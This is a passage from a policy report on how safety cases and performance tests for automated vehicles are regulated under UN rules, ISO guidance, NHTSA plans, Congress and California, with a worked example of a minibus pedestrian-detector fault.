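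The company finds that the software misclassified the bag as a person in low sunlight. It searches its records and finds 40 similar stops in 200,000 miles, or one every 5,000 miles. The company had claimed in its safety case that there would be no more than one every 50,000 miles. The claim is false, so the company has to correct either the vehicle or the argument.

SAE proposed that authorities judge whether such a problem poses an unreasonable risk by how often it happens and how serious it is. A rate ten times higher than claimed and an injured cyclist would be strong grounds for action. But the company should not simply make the detector less sensitive, because the minibus might then fail to brake for a real person. The European Commission and its research centre proposed guidance for such decisions, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. The company should consider the consequences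 of the problem and the effects of any change. It could keep the minibuses off the route at sunset while it retrains the detector.

The authority has more power than the safety assessor of a company that only follows UL 4600, because it can withdraw type approval if the vehicles no longer meet the requirements.

The Alliance thinks the thresholds are too low. A person who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as injured, and a minor sensor fault could leave a car needing a tow truck. American experience partly supports this complaint. In 2025, NHTSA reduced its own reporting requirements because some kinds of crash seldom led to follow-up. It still received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems in about half a year. Between June 2025 and July 2026, its contacts with companies about crashes, including those involving driver assistance, contributed to seven investigations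 and seven recalls. A higher threshold for single reports would do less harm if manufacturers still had to count the minor events and report the totals, because a pattern of needless braking can appear long before anyone is badly hurt.

### How the UN rules compare with UL 4600

| | UL 4600 | UN rules |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | The Regulation binds manufacturers seeking approval; the GTR works through national law |
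| Content | Long lists of topics for the safety case | Required driving behaviour, with a safety case, SMS, testing and reporting |
| Handover to a person | Excludes whether the person has enough time | Covers the person's readiness and the handover |
| Assessment | Development team and an independent assessor | Independent reviewer, then the authority |
| If the case fails | The developer does not conform, but may still launch where the law allows | The authority can refuse approval under the Regulation |
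| After launch | Safety performance indicators linked to claims | Monitoring, with reports to the authority |

A manufacturer can use UL 4600's longer lists of topics to find scenarios for its UN safety case. Like UL 4600, the UN rules set no acceptable number of deaths or injuries.

They also differ on harm to animals, which UL 4600 includes among the losses a safety case has to consider. Sentient Futures, an organisation that took part in the UN talks, proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. The negotiators postponed the question, although the draft already listed animal behaviour among the things a vehicle may encounter.

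The UN draft is more definite about what happens after a crash. It requires the vehicle to remain stationary unless a "road safety agent", such as a police officer, directs it to move. This rule would have directly addressed the behaviour of the Cruise car in San Francisco that registered a collision but then tried to pull over, dragging a pedestrian. The Alliance objects that help can take a long time to arrive in some parts of the United States. That is a good reason to let a remote operator move the vehicle after checking the scene, but not to let the software decide alone.

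The working group says the first versions do not address remote assistance or connectivity, and it lists the safety case requirements among the subjects to improve. It has a further three years for this work and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, plans to submit draft amendments by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not the "definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

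### Two ISO documents that help with the argument

The UN rules do not explain how to build each part of the argument. Two guidance documents from ISO, the international standards organisation, offer more help. ISO published them more quickly than it would a full standard, and following them does not guarantee approval.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 guidance on AI in road vehicles, the manufacturer should argue that an AI component meets its safety requirements and that its remaining errors do not create an unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from the whole development process: how engineers derived the requirements, what the data contain, how they trained and tested the model, and how they monitor it in use. The minibus company would use this document for its pedestrian detector.

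ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives guidance on designing the whole automated driving system, checking it against its requirements and validating it in its intended use. The argument has to draw on all three activities to show that the vehicle is safe enough across its ODD. For the minibus, the claim about the detector would support a larger claim about avoiding pedestrians, which also depends on the brakes, the planned route and the response to a fault.

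The Alliance wants authorities to accept work manufacturers have already done under older standards, such as ISO 26262, where it covers the same subject. This would spare manufacturers from rewriting sound documents under new headings, a problem British test sites also had. An assessor would still have to check that the older work covers automated driving, because ISO 26262 deals only with faults.

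### Why American law asks for tests

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can test the cars afterwards and require a recall. The statute, reproduced in OMB.report's *U.S.C. Title 49*, requires each standard to be "stated in objective terms". A manufacturer can measure whether its car stops within a certain distance, but it cannot measure in the same way whether its safety case is convincing.

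The Alliance concludes that a safety case does not belong in a federal standard. It suggests a separate documentation regulation, similar to the existing duties to report defects and crashes. NHTSA could then read or audit a safety case without approving the vehicle in advance. This seems the easiest way to fit the GTR into American law. It would also suit the Alliance's members, who would not have to wait for government approval before launching a vehicle.

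The GTR also requires vehicles to obey traffic law, which would be difficult to include in an American federal standard. States and cities write most of their own traffic rules, and many of these call for judgement. For example, it is hard to measure whether a vehicle meets a rule to "drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions".

Manufacturers also fear that an injured person's lawyers will quote the risks recorded in a safety case. The Alliance wants protection against having such analyses used as admissions. Engineers may write less openly about their doubts if there is no protection, but too much would keep an injured person from finding out that the company knew about the danger.

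### NHTSA's plans

NHTSA has for years considered federal rules on the safety of automated driving. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), it asked the public how to define and assess that safety. In January 2025, *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* proposed a voluntary programme that included independent assessments of companies' safety processes. NHTSA has since withdrawn the proposal.

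On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it was starting work on performance requirements, listed in the government's regulatory agenda as RIN 2127-AM99. NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies", the things an automated vehicle must be able to do, and to write objective and repeatable tests for them. TTNews' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026) reports that Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. The tests might begin with construction zones, which Waymo's cars have recently driven through at speed, and school buses, for which they have repeatedly failed to slow or stop.

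Morrison hopes to finish before the presidential term ends in January 2029. The law firm Sidley doubts this, noting in *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) that the project is still at the "pre-rule" stage, with no proposed text. In early 2025, NHTSA wrote, in a passage the Alliance quotes, that the data, methods and metrics for such standards did not yet exist.

NHTSA is further along with other work. During 2026, it proposed changes to existing standards that assume a human driver, including those for windscreen wipers, gear displays and brake pedals. According to *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026), the agency proposed new equipment rules in October for vehicles that only a computer can drive, including rules on cyan lights. These proposals would remove obstacles or change the equipment, but they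 would not test how well the vehicle drives.

### Congress and California

NHTSA has not required safety cases for automated vehicles, but the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill from Representative Bob Latta, would make developers prepare them. A House subcommittee advanced the bill in February 2026. Senator Edward Markey's Stay in Your Lane Act, introduced in 2025, would instead require manufacturers to define an ODD and keep their vehicles inside it.

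California has set its own rules ahead of federal law. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The state's 2026 rules, which also allowed heavy autonomous trucks, require companies to submit a safety case and complete a set number of test miles at each stage.

| Measure | Safety case required? | Status |
|---|---|---|
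| NHTSA performance requirements (RIN 2127-AM99) | No, objective tests planned | Pre-rule stage in July 2026 |
| NHTSA changes to existing standards | No | Proposals published during 2026 |
| NHTSA's voluntary programme | No, but independent assessment of safety processes | Withdrawn |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Yes | Advanced by a House subcommittee in February 2026 |
| Stay in Your Lane Act | No | Introduced in 2025 |
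| California's 2026 rules | Yes | In use, with a union lawsuit seeking repeal |

California's mileage rule requires 50,000 miles per stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. A clerk can check either figure in minutes. But to show that its vehicles injure fewer people than human drivers do, a developer would need to cover about eight times the higher figure without a reported injury. The required miles can reveal common faults, and California relies on the safety case to address rare ones.

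### Fixed tests or an argument

A fixed test treats every manufacturer alike. Suppose NHTSA required a car to stop for a school bus with flashing lights, approaching from either direction, in daylight and at night. Any laboratory could buy a car and run the test, and a court could decide from a recording whether the car had passed. Good writers would give a company no advantage. The car itself would have to pass, whereas the Nimrod's safety case passed on paper alone.

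Such a test also gives a small company a clear target and predictable costs. It does not depend on assessors who understand both safety engineering and machine learning. The Alliance believes that no country has enough such assessors to review safety cases in the depth the GTR calls for. Its members would benefit from lighter review, but participants in ExamAI and in Zenzic's workshops reported similar shortages.

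Passing a few test runs is weak evidence that a driving system is reliable. If a car stops for a bus ten times out of ten, the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that it fails less than 26% of the time. Manufacturers can also design for the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Similarly, a driving system could become very good at stopping for one model of bus on one track. Regulators can make this harder by changing the bus, the road and the lighting without notice, though each change makes the test a little less uniform.

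The greater difficulty is the number of possible situations. If ten features of a scene, such as the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of a cyclist, can each take five values, there are almost 10 million combinations. A track that ran one test every minute would need more than 18 years to cover them once. A regulator has to choose a few hundred, and will choose mostly from situations that have already caused trouble. For example, few people would have proposed a test with a pedestrian trapped under the car before October 2023.

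With a safety case, the regulator can ask the manufacturer, which knows the design, to look for such situations. The manufacturer then has to explain why its tests are enough for that design. Fixed rules can also obstruct unexpected designs. NHTSA's standards required driverless cars to have manual brake pedals long after engineers knew that nobody would press them, and the agency needed a formal proposal to begin changing this. A rule requiring manufacturers to argue that the car can always stop would have covered cars with and without pedals.

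Regulators can combine tests with safety cases. The EU's existing regulation for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, combines performance requirements and tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Regulators could write tests for situations they already know about, such as responding to school buses and sirens or staying stopped after a collision, and refuse any vehicle that fails, however good its safety case. The safety case would then have to cover the situations for which nobody has written a test.

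Neither the GTR nor the American plan fully does this yet. The draft GTR let each country decide whether to run confirmatory tests, so an authority could accept a safety case without testing the vehicle. NHTSA is planning tests but no safety case, so a car could pass them all without its maker ever explaining why it should be safe in situations the tests don't cover.
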